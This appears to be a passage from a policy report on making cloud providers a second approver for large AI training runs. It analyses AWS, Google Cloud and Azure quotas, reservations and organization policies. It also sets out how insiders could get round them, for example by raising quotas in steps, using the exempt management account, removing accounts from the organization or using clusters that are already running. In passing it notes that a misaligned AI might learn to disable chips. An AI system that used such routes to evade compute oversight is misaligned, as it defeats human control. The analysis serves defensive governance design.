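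- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.
- The H100 already has counters that track its operations. Adapting them would be cheapest, but they were made for debugging and can be reached through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined opponent.

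Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the chips in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is right, a different second approver is needed in the meantime.

Even a finished chip would need people to inspect it. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. In a rented data center, the provider's staff could inspect the chips, but in a lab's own building the inspectors would have to come from outside.

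Sastry and colleagues say that only extreme scenarios might justify the start switch. It would stop one reckless party from acting alone, but it would also give great power to everyone who held a veto. If the chips could be disabled remotely, criminals or a misaligned AI system might learn to disable them. In a footnote, they add that data center management software could enforce such rules instead of hardware, and that many cloud providers already run similar software. So a provider could offer a weaker version of the check much sooner, although its own administrators could bypass it.

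### Confidentiality and neutrality

Labs have good reason not to share their plans with cloud providers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models as well as renting out machines, so a lab that asks one of them to approve a training run shows its plans to a competitor. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud customers already want assurance that the provider is not stealing their intellectual property. They add that even the amount of computing behind a model is valuable information, because rivals can use it to work out how much they would have to spend to match the model.

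The usual reply is that the provider needs very little new information. Ansari rates monitoring based on existing billing records as deployable today, and a provider that only grants or refuses access would not need to see the lab's data or code.

This answers most of the objection. But the provider would still learn from a request for approval that a block of chip-hours is one large training run and when the lab wants to start it, which billing data may not show. The lab could limit who sees this by sending requests to a small compliance team that isn't allowed to share them with the provider's AI developers. Sastry and colleagues also suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could show that a statement about a run is true without revealing anything else.

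Others may object that infrastructure companies should be neutral. We don't expect a phone company to decide which lawful calls to connect. Sastry and colleagues take seriously the argument that much of the economic success of digital technology comes from people being able to use computers without asking permission. They see no sign that providers currently use their position for political or ideological ends, but they acknowledge that this could change, and they compare that position to the power social media companies have over speech.

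Advocates of provider enforcement answer the neutrality objection by taking away the provider's discretion. A provider that only checks for a license or the board's consent takes no position on whether the run is a good idea, and a lab that requires its board's consent has itself asked for the check. The objection is much stronger against a provider that applies its own views on AI safety, which is a reason to write the grounds for refusal into the contract.

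### Market power and state pressure

A few companies own most of the large data centers, and giving them a veto would make AI labs even more dependent on them. Sastry and colleagues warn that tighter control over computing concentrates economic and political power, and that corporations may try to use the state's share of that power for their own ends. A provider that competes with a lab could delay the lab's training run without refusing it, by asking for another document each week, and use the time to get ahead with its own model.

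Advocates can reply that providers already have much of this power. A cloud company can decline to sell capacity or renew a contract for commercial reasons, usually without explanation. A narrow approval rule would give it fewer excuses to refuse, and Heim and colleagues want developers to be able to appeal. This reply holds only if the rule also limits delay. A contract could set a deadline of a few days and send the request to an independent arbitrator if the provider missed it. Treating silence as consent would be simpler, but it would let an executive start a run by arranging for nobody to answer.

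The most serious objection is that a government could use the same control. Egan and Heim's scheme deliberately lets the government order a provider to stop serving a developer that breaks the rules. But a head of government who wanted to seize power could use it to favor an allied lab and hold back the others. Having only a few providers would make this easier. Sastry and colleagues list entrenching authoritarian regimes among the dangers of governing AI through computing power.

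They propose putting limits in the statute, including on what regulators may demand and from whom. They also recommend judicial review, inspectors within the regulator, protection for whistleblowers and public reports. Amodei's call for a defined administrative process has the same purpose. A contract could also require the provider to tell the lab's board about any government request to withhold approval, unless the law forbids disclosure.

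Giving a government the second approval is also safer than giving it full control of the machines. Someone who captures the approver can stop a lab's training runs but cannot start one, because the lab must still consent. A government could still favor one lab by blocking all the others, without needing to start any runs itself. Licensing agencies and government-held chip keys carry the same danger. A private provider at least has customers to lose and can challenge an order in court, whereas an agency that answers to the president who gave the order may simply obey.

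## Service quotas, quota reviews and capacity reservations

Cloud providers already review some customers' requests for computing power, but they designed these reviews mainly to ration machines. If providers asked the right questions, a second approval might need little more than an extra line on an existing form. However, a lab that already has enough machines can start a large training run without going through any of these reviews.

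### What a quota counts

AWS divides its data centers into geographic areas called Regions. Each quota applies to an account or a Region, according to AWS's *Service Quotas* (2024). AWS sets a default value for each quota, and customers can ask for more if the quota is adjustable. A new or little-used account may get less than the default.

The main AWS quota for AI machines counts virtual processors, or vCPUs, rather than AI chips. A vCPU is a share of the ordinary processors in each machine. According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, the quota for machines rented on demand limits the total vCPUs of all running machines of one family in one account and Region. The P family, which contains the machines with Nvidia's training chips, has a default quota of zero in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, so a new customer there cannot start one without an increase.

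A common P machine has 192 vCPUs and eight H100 chips, according to *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026), a prompt that AWS offers startups for use with AI assistants. Ten of these machines use 1,920 vCPUs of quota. A machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips also has 192 vCPUs and draws on the same quota, so a lab that replaces its H100 machines with B200 machines gets more computation without a quota increase.

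Google Cloud limits the number of GPUs, or graphics processing units, the chips most labs use for training. Each GPU family has its own quota, which applies to one region and one project, a container for a customer's machines and data. Most Google Cloud quotas apply to a single project, so machines in one project do not reduce the allowance of another. A few quotas apply to a folder of projects or to the whole organization.

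A quota on AWS or Google Cloud usually limits only one part of a company. An engineer with access to five Google Cloud projects has five separate quotas, and an AWS customer has a separate quota in every Region. To limit a whole lab, someone would have to add up all its quotas and control who can open new accounts or projects.

Google Cloud says it sets quotas for fairness between customers and to prevent sudden surges in demand from overloading its services. AWS says it sets them to guarantee the availability of its resources. Neither company mentions what customers do with the machines as a reason.

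### How AWS reviews a request

An employee can request a higher quota by choosing the quota in the AWS console and entering a new number, or by running a one-line command. In Jamison's examples, the command specifies only the service, the quota, the new value and the Region. The employee needs a permission to request increases but does not have to be senior.

AWS usually approves smaller quota increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff, who can approve, refuse or partly grant them, according to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*. The guide doesn't specify how large a "smaller" increase can be. Jamison puts the typical wait at 15 minutes to 48 hours.

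Jamison attributes refusals to a customer's short usage history or to too large a jump in the quota, and suggests asking for a smaller increase first or sending support staff a business case. This advice makes sense for a startup whose request looks odd only because the company is new, but it also means a patient customer can reach a high quota in steps that each look ordinary compared with the last.

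Some increases need no request from an employee. AWS automatically raises on-demand quotas as a customer's use grows. In November 2025, it also introduced an optional feature that adjusts quotas across many of its services (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*, once a customer switches the feature on, it requests an increase when use of a quota passes 80%, and again at 95%. Software approves or refuses these requests without opening a support case or giving detailed reasons for a refusal. The feature covers only quotas that AWS can approve automatically, and customers can exclude any they prefer to manage themselves. If the software refuses an increase, an employee can still submit the request by hand, and a support engineer may consider circumstances that the software did not.

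### How Google Cloud reviews a request

On Google Cloud, an employee needs the Quota Administrator role or equivalent permissions to request a quota change. The online form sometimes includes a box for describing the request. According to Google Cloud, the API has a "justification" field and a field for a contact email address in case Google needs more information.

Automated systems evaluate most requests for quota increases, using factors such as the availability of machines and how long the customer has used Google Cloud. Google keeps the full criteria secret, partly to stop customers from gaming them. It passes some requests to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider a customer's particular circumstances. Google may ask for payment in advance and may grant only part of the increase.

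Secret criteria are a sensible protection against fraud, but they would be a serious flaw in a second approver. A lab's board needs to know what the approver checked, and without the criteria it cannot tell whether anyone considered the training run or only the supply of chips.

Google's equivalent of the AWS feature is the quota adjuster, which monitors a customer's peak use and, when this approaches the quota, requests an increase of typically 10% to 20%. Four to eight such increases would double a quota. Google Cloud says the adjuster covers several GPU quotas, including the number of GPUs per family and the total across all regions. A customer needs enough usage history to qualify. An insider whose jobs gradually used more chips could get a larger allowance without filing a request, although Google can refuse an increase and the adjuster's requests appear in the customer's records.

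### Caps that customers set themselves

A Google Cloud customer can also lower many of its own quotas. A company might cap a project at 50 GPUs so that a programming mistake cannot start 500. The quota adjuster does not change a quota that the customer has capped manually. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview*, customers can usually request increases only for individual projects, but they can also request decreases for folders and whole organizations. This makes it easier for a lab to limit many projects at once.

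But an employee with permission to set a cap can also remove it by returning the quota to its default and ticking a box to acknowledge the removal. A lab could reserve this permission for a security officer, but an administrator who assigns permissions could revoke it on the chief executive's orders.

The AWS form for increasing quotas accepts only numbers above the current value, so a lab can't use it to lower a limit. On either service, a lab can instead write an organization policy that forbids quota requests. That policy is only as strong as the lab's control over who can change it.

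### Reserving machines in advance

A quota does not guarantee that any machines are available, so a customer planning a large training run also has to reserve them. AWS and Google Cloud both offer reservations of fixed size and length that a customer can book online, as well as larger ones that take more planning.

| Reservation | Size | Length | Provider's review | Effect on quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
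| AWS Capacity Block | Up to 64 machines per block and 256 per organization on any date | 1 to 182 days | Customer chooses from available dates | Does not use the on-demand quota |
| AWS future-dated reservation | At least 32 vCPUs | Usually a commitment of at least 14 days | Typically within 5 days | Uses the on-demand quota |
| Google Cloud calendar mode | Up to 80 GPU machines per request | 1 to 90 days | Within a minute | Needs no GPU quota |
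| Google Cloud, through an account team | Multiples of two machines, depending on availability | Customer chooses the dates | Within a few minutes, after staff draft the request | Google raises the quota automatically |

A Capacity Block is a group of AI machines that AWS places close together to exchange data quickly. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* lists model training as one of the main uses. The customer checks the available dates and books a block up to eight weeks ahead. Capacity Blocks have separate quotas from the on-demand quota. Jamison includes them among the quotas that a startup can ask AWS to raise, so the limit of 256 machines may not be final.

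When a customer requests a future-dated reservation, AWS decides whether it can supply the machines. According to AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations*, it considers its supply forecast, the size of the request, how far ahead the customer is asking and how long the customer commits to keeping the machines. A customer can ask up to 120 days in advance, and AWS recommends asking at least eight weeks ahead.

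Google's calendar mode is much faster. Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* recommends it for work that includes pretraining and fine-tuning. The customer checks availability and submits a request, which Google reviews within a minute. The only error the guide describes at this stage is a shortage of machines.

Larger blocks go through an account team, the Google staff who look after a particular customer. The customer tells the team what it wants, and Google drafts a request for the customer to check and submit. Google then approves the request within a few minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*. The account team has already dealt with the request by then, so the fast approval can be misleading. If Google wanted a person to look into a large training run, the natural time would be while the account team is handling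 the request.

The account team's involvement also means the quota provides no separate check on whether the sale is a good idea. If the project's quota is too small for the reserved machines, Google raises it when the reservation starts. The same is probably true of dedicated clusters, since a provider is unlikely to build one for a customer and then deny them the quota to use it.

### Whether any review asks what the machines are for

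Google doesn't ask customers what they will run in either of its reservation processes. In calendar mode, the customer must specify the number and type of machines, the dates, the location, a name for the reservation and whether other projects may share it. The account team asks for more, including preferences for maintenance and for replacing faulty machines. AWS's published factors for judging a future-dated reservation concern supply and commitment.

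Providers can learn more about a customer's planned workload through quota reviews. Google has a justification field, and AWS support staff sometimes ask about the use case when a customer wants a large increase. Jamison's prompt tells an AI assistant to collect a business justification from the customer, covering the use case, the expected size of the workload and how long the customer needs the machines. Together with the number of chips, these answers would let a provider estimate the total computation and compare it with a threshold. However, the command the assistant then writes has no field for these answers, so they matter only if the request reaches a person.

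An insider could also answer truthfully. Jamison suggests "Large-scale AI model training" as one use case. That would describe what a rogue chief executive was doing, and to a cloud company it is an ordinary reason to want more chips. Neither company's procedure requires evidence that the customer's board has approved the work, though a redesigned review could require it.

Microsoft's rule on cryptocurrency mining is a precedent for approval based on purpose. Customers need the company's written permission to mine on its online services, and it grants this only for testing and research on detecting security threats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly bans crypto mining on its cloud services*. Microsoft said that mining can disrupt its services and is often linked to fraud. The rule is in the contract, separate from the quota system, and Microsoft still has to detect mining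 by customers who never ask. But it shows that a hyperscaler is willing to require permission for a specific lawful use of its machines. Mining is an easier case than AI training, because cloud companies lose little by turning miners away, while labs that train large models are among their best customers.

### What mining attacks show about quotas

Cryptocurrency miners have also tested quotas in practice. Mining on rented machines costs more than it earns, so criminals use stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay. In 2023, Microsoft described attacks like this that had cost victims more than $300,000 in fees. The intruders signed in with stolen credentials, nearly always to accounts without multi-factor authentication. They then created many machines, often with GPUs, which mine much faster than ordinary processors.

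Quotas limited these thefts. Intruders who lacked permission to request increases used the existing quota, often exhausting it in several regions. Others raised the quota, sometimes up to a month before they created any machines. Microsoft considers this risky for an intruder because increases are reviewed and some require a support ticket. When its investigators suspect this kind of abuse, they check early for unexpected quota increases. Microsoft also advises customers to keep little unused quota. MITRE's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2023), part of a public catalog of attack methods, recommends regularly checking which users can request quota changes.

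The intruders described in AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* worked much faster, and had miners running within 10 minutes of getting in. Their campaign began on November 2, 2025, and used stolen credentials with close to administrator-level access. They first looked up the victim's quotas to find out how many machines they could start. Then they made trial requests, which test whether a user has permission to start a machine without starting it.

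The intruders then created 14 groups of machines that would grow automatically, up to 999 machines each. When these groups reached their limits, the intruders started more machines individually to use up the remaining quota. The victims' unused quota was enough for this, and AWS mentions no request for a higher one.

Other intruders asked the provider for higher quotas. *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog, describes a campaign against Azure customers in which the intruders used stolen accounts mainly to guess passwords and send spam. They filed a support ticket under a stolen identity to raise one quota to 960 processor cores in multiple regions. They sent a similar request from a guest account they had added to the victim's system. The machines they created with the stolen account were gone within three hours, while those created with the guest account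 ran for a full day.

Pranavahebbar recommends treating a quota as a credit limit and setting alerts for large or sudden use. This is a good comparison. A credit limit caps what a thief can spend before the cardholder notices, but the bank does not normally ask what a purchase is for, and it often raises the limit for customers who spend heavily and pay on time.

A lab insider is in a much better position than these intruders. The warning signs in Microsoft's cases included a user who had never created machines before, a company that had never used GPUs and activity in unfamiliar regions. An AI lab uses GPUs every day, and its staff create machines as part of their jobs. Miners also had to work quickly before the account owner saw the bill, but a lab's chief executive can approve the spending. The attacks are good evidence that quotas and alerts can contain an outsider with a stolen password.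 Those controls might also catch a careless engineer, but the attacks provide little evidence about whether they would contain someone with real authority over the account.

### How much quota a large training run needs

Suppose that a company with no machines of its own wants to do $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days on rented H100s. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. This assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without it the speed is half as high, or about 989 trillion, as University of Tübingen's *H100* notes. Training normally does not use sparsity, so the lower figure is the right one here. At 40% utilization, the company needs

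$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 32{,}500 \text{ chips},$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With eight chips per machine, this is about 4,060 machines and 780,000 vCPUs of AWS quota.

The figure of $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second from Davidson and colleagues is about twice the one in this calculation. It matches the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers with sparsity, or its peak without sparsity for 8-bit numbers, which take less work to multiply. A lab training with 16-bit numbers without sparsity would need about 70 million chip-hours for $10^{26}$ operations instead of 35 million. With 5,000 chips, the run would take about 19 months instead of nine and a half.

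The limits would be a real obstacle for a new customer. The company would have to raise its quota from a default of zero to 780,000 vCPUs, and a request that size would almost certainly reach AWS's support staff. It would also need about 16 times as many machines as the standard limit on Capacity Blocks allows. On Google Cloud, it would need 51 calendar-mode requests of the maximum size, all approved for the same dates.

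The standard limits still allow a good deal of training. An organization can hold up to 256 machines in Capacity Blocks, with 2,048 H100s in total. Over the maximum of 182 days, these could do about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. Newer chips would do more.

### Chips at one time and total computation

The 90 days in the example are a choice. A company with fewer chips can train for longer, and one with more can finish sooner:

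| H100s in use | AWS quota (vCPUs) | Time to reach $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 192,000 | 1 year |
| 32,500 | 780,000 | 90 days |
| 97,500 | 2.3 million | 30 days |
| 700,000 | 16.8 million | 4 days |

A quota alone could rule out a run of $10^{26}$ operations within a year only if it kept the customer below about 8,000 H100s in total. A frontier lab could not do its normal work with so few chips, because it also needs them for experiments and for answering users' questions.

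The last row of the table is closer to what a large lab uses. At up to 700 watts each, 700,000 H100s draw as much as 490 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network add several hundred megawatts. Cooling and other overhead add another 20% to 50% to that total, according to Epoch AI, so a data center with this many chips would need roughly one gigawatt. One site can now hold that many. Epoch AI projected that the largest data center of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s.

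Suppose a lab already rents 700,000 H100s and uses most of them to serve its customers. Its quotas and reservations must already cover them. If an insider moves all of them to training, the number of chips and vCPUs in use stays the same, so nobody has to request a higher quota or a new reservation. The training run could reach $10^{26}$ operations in just over four days.

Four days is a best case for the insider. Chips that serve users are often spread over several sites, without the fast connections that pretraining needs, and very few training programs could run 700,000 chips at 40% utilization. Customers would also notice at once if the lab's products stopped working.

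A slower run would be easier to hide. The 32,500 chips in the 90-day example are less than 5% of 700,000, and a lab could probably take them from its services without customers noticing much. Some might already be idle. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, partly because of idle time. An insider who controlled how the lab divided its chips could find enough for a large training run without asking the provider for anything.

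A quota on total computation would deal with part of this. Google Cloud already has rate quotas, which limit how much of a resource a customer can use in a given period, such as requests per minute. A provider could limit chip-hours in the same way, as in Egan and Heim's running total. For 16-bit training on H100s, a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would translate to an allowance of about 70 million chip-hours.

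But a lab serving users with 700,000 chips would use 16.8 million chip-hours a day and exhaust this allowance in just over four days, even if it trained nothing. The provider would have to either raise the allowance so far that a secret training run would fit within it, or find out which chip-hours went to training.

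## Who can lift an AWS or Google Cloud organization policy

A service quota limits an account or project, regardless of who is using it. A lab can use an organization policy more selectively, to bar most of its accounts from starting AI machines at all. The policy's value as a check depends on who at the lab can lift it.

### How AWS applies a service control policy

An AWS organization is a tree of accounts. The root is at the top, and below it are organizational units, which work like folders for accounts. The management account owns the organization, and all the others are member accounts. An administrator can attach a service control policy (SCP) to the root, a unit or a single account.

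An SCP sets an upper limit on what an account's users can do but doesn't grant them any permissions, as AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains. An engineer can start a machine only if the SCPs and the engineer's own permissions both allow it. SCPs apply even to users with full administrator rights in a member account and to the account's root user, the original login that can otherwise do almost anything there.

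According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an action needs a service control policy (SCP) that allows it at every level from the organization's root to the account, and a denial at any level blocks it. If a lab bans GPU machines across its research unit, an SCP that allows everything in one research account does not lift the ban.

AWS starts every new organizational unit and account with the FullAWSAccess policy, which allows everything. The simplest way to ban something is to leave this policy in place and add a rule that denies it. AWS warns against relying only on lists of allowed actions, because a broad list can cancel out a narrower one.

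### An example policy for AWS

This SCP stops member accounts from starting AI machines and from requesting higher quotas:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DenyAiMachines",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "ec2:InstanceType": ["p*", "g*", "trn*"] }
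      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyQuotaIncreases",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease",
        "servicequotas:CreateSupportCase",
        "servicequotas:StartAutoManagement"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement covers `RunInstances`, the action that starts machines in EC2, AWS's main machine-rental service. Its condition checks the machine type, and each asterisk stands for any ending. `p*` matches the P family, which has Nvidia's training chips, and `g*` matches GPU machines used mainly for graphics and for running trained models. Machine types beginning with `trn` contain Trainium, AWS's own training chip.

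This statement follows a pattern in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)*, but AWS's version denies every machine type except one small one. AWS's version is safer because it blocks each new family of AI machines until someone adds it to the list of exceptions, while a lab with the policy above has to remember to ban each new family.

The second statement uses action names from AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Service Quotas*. It stops users from requesting an increase, turning a request into a support case, or switching on automatic quota management. Automatic management stays on in any account that already uses it, so the lab should turn it off before applying the policy. The policy cannot stop AWS from automatically raising on-demand quotas as the lab's use grows, or stop an employee from phoning the lab's account manager at AWS to ask for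 an increase.

### Other routes to AI machines on AWS

A ban on `RunInstances` leaves several other routes open or partly open:

- SageMaker, AWS's managed AI service, starts machines on the customer's behalf. An SCP can check the machine type when someone starts a SageMaker training job or creates a HyperPod cluster, which is a long-lived cluster for large jobs. This needs a separate statement, because SageMaker has its own action names and puts `ml.` in front of its machine types.
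- A SageMaker training plan allocates machines for a given period. The only conditions AWS lists for creating one concern tags, the labels that customers attach to resources. The lab would have to forbid training plans altogether or limit them to a few people.
- AWS treats Capacity Blocks, other capacity reservations, fleets of machines and requests for Spot machines (spare capacity at a discount) as separate resources. A reservation does not start a machine by itself, but it can commit the lab to paying for thousands of them.
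- Some AWS container services also start EC2 machines. A ban on launches can block these services, so AWS publishes a policy with an exception for them. A lab that copies the exception should check that it does not readmit GPU machines.
- An engineer may be able to start a permitted machine and then change its type. Instruqt, a company that runs online software training, covers this in its example policy by restricting `ModifyInstanceAttribute` as well as `RunInstances`.

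AWS also warns that a policy banning all but one type of disk cannot stop someone from converting an existing disk to a banned type, because the condition checks the disk's type before the change. A lab should therefore test each way someone could get a banned disk type before it relies on the ban.

In May 2026, AWS (2026) doubled the maximum length of an SCP to 10,240 characters and raised the number of SCPs that a customer can attach at one point in the tree from five to 10, which gives labs more room to write these rules.

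### What service control policies do not restrict

AWS service control policies (SCPs) don't affect users in the management account, so anyone there with ordinary permission to start GPU machines can do so. This exemption is useful if an administrator mistakenly leaves the root without any policy that allows actions. Every member account then stops working, but users in the management account can still fix the problem.

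AWS's *Best practices for the management account* recommends restricting access to this account and keeping machines and data out of it. Many customers run other work there anyway. In *Implementing Security Invariants in an AWS Management Account*, Farris (2024) blames AWS for letting customers set up an organization from an account they were already using. A management account that has never run AI work is less of a problem, because its GPU quota is probably close to zero and an insider would first have to pass a quota review.

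SCPs also do not restrict service-linked roles, which some AWS services use to act in a customer's account. Auto Scaling, which adds machines automatically, is one of these services, and the cryptocurrency miners of November 2025 used it. A lab that bans GPU machines should therefore also control who can create or enlarge Auto Scaling groups.

An SCP applies to an account only while the account belongs to the organization, so an engineer who could remove an account would free it from all of the organization's SCPs. AWS now adds an SCP by default that stops member accounts from leaving or closing, but only in organizations that customers created in its web console after July 10, 2026. An established lab's organization is almost certainly older, so the lab has to add this SCP itself.

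### How Google Cloud applies a constraint

Google Cloud customers keep their projects in folders, under a single organization. An administrator can enforce an organization policy constraint on the organization, a folder or a project. The constraint limits how a resource, such as a virtual machine, can be configured, rather than what users can do, as an AWS service control policy (SCP) does. Google Cloud therefore has no equivalent of AWS's management account, which is exempt from SCPs. An administrator who wants to create a machine that the policy forbids has to change the policy first.

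Google writes the built-in constraints, and the customer switches them on or fills in the values. One of them limits the regions where a customer can create resources. For finer control, the customer writes a custom constraint with its own condition. This one blocks machines from two of Google's main GPU families:

```yaml
name: organizations/123456789/customConstraints/custom.denyAiMachines
resourceTypes:
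- compute.googleapis.com/Instance
methodTypes:
- CREATE
- UPDATE
condition: "resource.machineType.contains('/machineTypes/a3') ||
  resource.machineType.contains('/machineTypes/a4')"
actionType: DENY
displayName: No A3 or A4 machines
description: Ask the training committee to approve an exception.
```

The condition checks whether the machine type's name contains `a3` or `a4`. The A3 family includes machines with H100s, and the A4 family has newer Nvidia chips. If the condition is true, Google refuses the request and shows the user the description as an error message, so the lab can use the description to explain how to get approval. The constraint does nothing until the administrator creates a policy that enforces it. The policy takes up to 15 minutes to take effect, according to Google Cloud's *Custom constraints*.

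Google tests the condition when someone creates a machine and, if the list includes `UPDATE`, when someone changes one. It does not apply new policies to existing resources, so a cluster of A3 machines that was running before the ban keeps running, and its users can keep giving it new training jobs. With `UPDATE`, Google refuses changes to those machines unless the change makes them comply with the rule.

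Google Cloud projects normally inherit the policies of the folders and organization above them, but an administrator can override an inherited policy at a lower level. AWS doesn't allow this for denials. Google Cloud's *Using constraints* describes another option for list constraints, which is to merge the project's list with the inherited one. An administrator can also make a policy depend on a tag, for instance to exempt projects tagged as approved for training. Anyone who can attach that tag can then exempt a project without changing the policy.

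As on AWS, the lab also has to cover other ways of getting computing power. Machines in Google's managed container service belong to node pools, a different type of resource that needs separate rules, as do Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Vertex AI, Google's managed AI service, has its own constraints for training jobs. An example constraint in Google Cloud's *Create custom organization policy constraints* permits these jobs only on one type of small machine without GPUs. Constraints can also set conditions on the type of chip, the number of chips per machine, the number of machines in a group and the job's time limit.

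### Azure's equivalent

Microsoft's version is Azure Policy. A customer can assign a rule to a management group (a set of subscriptions), a single subscription or a smaller group of resources. A rule with the "deny" effect blocks requests to create or change resources in ways that would break it, and one built-in rule limits which sizes of virtual machine users can create. Existing machines that break the rule keep running, but Azure marks them as non-compliant. Someone with the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role where the rule applies can remove it, but an ordinary engineer cannot. A Global Administrator of the company's user directory can take control of all its subscriptions and assign those roles to anyone. Azure's activity log keeps records of these changes for 90 days.

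### One request or the total

AWS and Google Cloud both apply organization policies to each request separately. AWS lists conditions for a machine's type, location and network settings, but not for how many others the lab is running. An SCP can therefore ban P machines, but it cannot cap their number at 1,000. For a SageMaker training job, it can limit the running time but not the number of machines.

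Google's constraints on Vertex AI can limit how many machines a training job uses and how long it runs. Suppose a lab allows each job at most 1,000 machines with eight H100s each, for no more than 30 days. One job could then use 5.8 million chip-hours, about a twelfth of the 70 million needed for $10^{26}$ operations. But an engineer could save the model at the end of each job and start the next job from that point. The thirteenth job would take the model past $10^{26}$ operations after about a year, even though every request complied with the policy.

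A lab can use other tools to add a running total. For example, AWS's budgeting tool can automatically attach a service control policy (SCP) when spending passes a set amount. That SCP would block new launches but would not stop machines already running. Like a quota on chip-hours, a spending limit also does not separate training from serving users.

Banning AI machines in all but a few closely watched accounts or projects may be more practical. The policy then doesn't have to count anything, only keep people from starting training runs elsewhere. The lab's job scheduler or a reviewer has to handle the runs inside the permitted accounts or projects.

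### An engineer

Suppose the lab has attached its ban at the root of its AWS organization and enforced it on its whole Google Cloud organization. The first insider is an engineer who has full administrator rights in one AWS member account and owns one Google Cloud project.

On AWS, only an organization's management account, or a member account it has allowed to manage policies (a delegated administrator), can detach a service control policy, according to AWS's *DetachPolicy*. On Google Cloud, changing an organization policy normally requires the Organization Policy Administrator role, which project owners do not get automatically. Google notes that other roles can include the same permissions, so a lab would need to check who has them.

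If the engineer tries to start a forbidden machine on AWS, the CloudTrail log records the refused request and who made it. The engineer could open a separate account with a personal credit card, but would have to pay for the machines and get the new account's quota raised.

For the engineer, the limit is external, because someone else controls it. The main gap is still a cluster that is already running.

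### A cloud administrator

The second insider manages the lab's cloud accounts and can lift the rule in several ways:

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the rule everywhere | Detach or rewrite the SCP, or disable SCPs for the whole organization | Delete the policy or rewrite the constraint |
| Lift it for one account or project | Remove the account from the organization | Override the policy on the project |
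| Get around it without changing it | Start machines in the management account | No equivalent |
| Account or role needed | Management account; a delegated administrator can change policies if its permissions allow | Organization Policy Administrator |
| Time to take effect | Immediate for detaching an SCP | Up to 15 minutes |

Disabling SCPs is the most drastic of these because AWS then detaches every SCP in the organization. Turning the feature back on does not reattach them, so the lab would have to do so by hand.

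Labs can spread this power among more people. AWS suggests, for example, delegating management of SCPs to the team in charge of security accounts. SCPs still apply to a delegated administrator's own account, so a lab could write one that prevents the delegate from detaching it. But the management account can still change every policy and cancel the delegation, as AWS explains.

Farris shows how to limit people inside the management account with permission boundaries, which cap what one user or role can do, much as an SCP caps a member account. Under this design, only the cloud administration team and an approved automated pipeline can change SCPs. The cloud administrator's role is exempt from the boundary, so the design as published would not stop the insider in this test.

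A lab could adapt it by reserving that permission for the pipeline, which would wait for two people to review each change. This would stop most administrators from acting alone, but some weak points would remain. Farris warns that a determined attacker could create a new user and act before the software attaches the boundary. Someone also has to administer the pipeline, and boundaries apply only to users and roles, so they do not bind the management account's root user.

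On Google Cloud, a lab can give the Organization Policy Administrator role to a security officer and keep it from the people who run the projects. But an Organization Administrator can grant the role, and a super administrator, who controls the company's Google user accounts, can make anyone an Organization Administrator. The separation works only if different people hold these roles and none of them can change it alone.

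All of these changes leave a record. CloudTrail logs when someone detaches an SCP and when an account leaves its organization or is removed. AWS's *CIRT insights* recommends investigating departures and removals unless they are part of approved work. Customers can view the last 90 days of administrative actions in each account but cannot edit this history. To keep a longer record, they have to set up their own log, which an administrator may be able to stop or delete. Google Cloud keeps its log of administrative changes for 400 days, and customers cannot turn it off.

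A log of policy changes helps only if someone other than the cloud administrator reads it. If the administrator is also the person who watches for changes, nobody else may see the evidence until long after the training run has finished. The policy is an outside limit on the administrator only if the lab has divided control so that lifting it takes a second person.

### An executive

The third insider is a chief executive who may never have signed in to a cloud account. The executive can order the person who controls the AWS management account to detach the SCP, or the person who holds the policy role on Google Cloud to delete the constraint. The administrator could refuse, but the executive could then ask one of the administrator's colleagues or appoint someone more obedient.

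If everyone with a login refused, the executive could try to take over the login for the management account's root user. Control of it depends on an email address, a password, a phone number and a second sign-in factor, all of which a company normally holds. AWS advises customers to make sure that recovering this login does not depend on any one person. This protects the company if an administrator falls ill or leaves, but it also means that no single employee can block the executive. AWS would presumably help official representatives of the company, its customer, regain access. On Google Cloud, the executive would need a super administrator to cooperate.

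A security team that manages service control policies (SCPs) as a delegated administrator can't stop the executive either, because the executive can have the delegation canceled from the management account. If each policy change requires two reviewers, the executive must persuade or replace two people instead of one. Davidson and colleagues value this kind of check, but both reviewers still work for the executive.

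The executive can also get around the policy without lifting it. The lab could open a new AWS organization, with its own management account and none of the old service control policies, or staff could use a cluster that is already running. Only the new organization would need machines and quotas from the provider.

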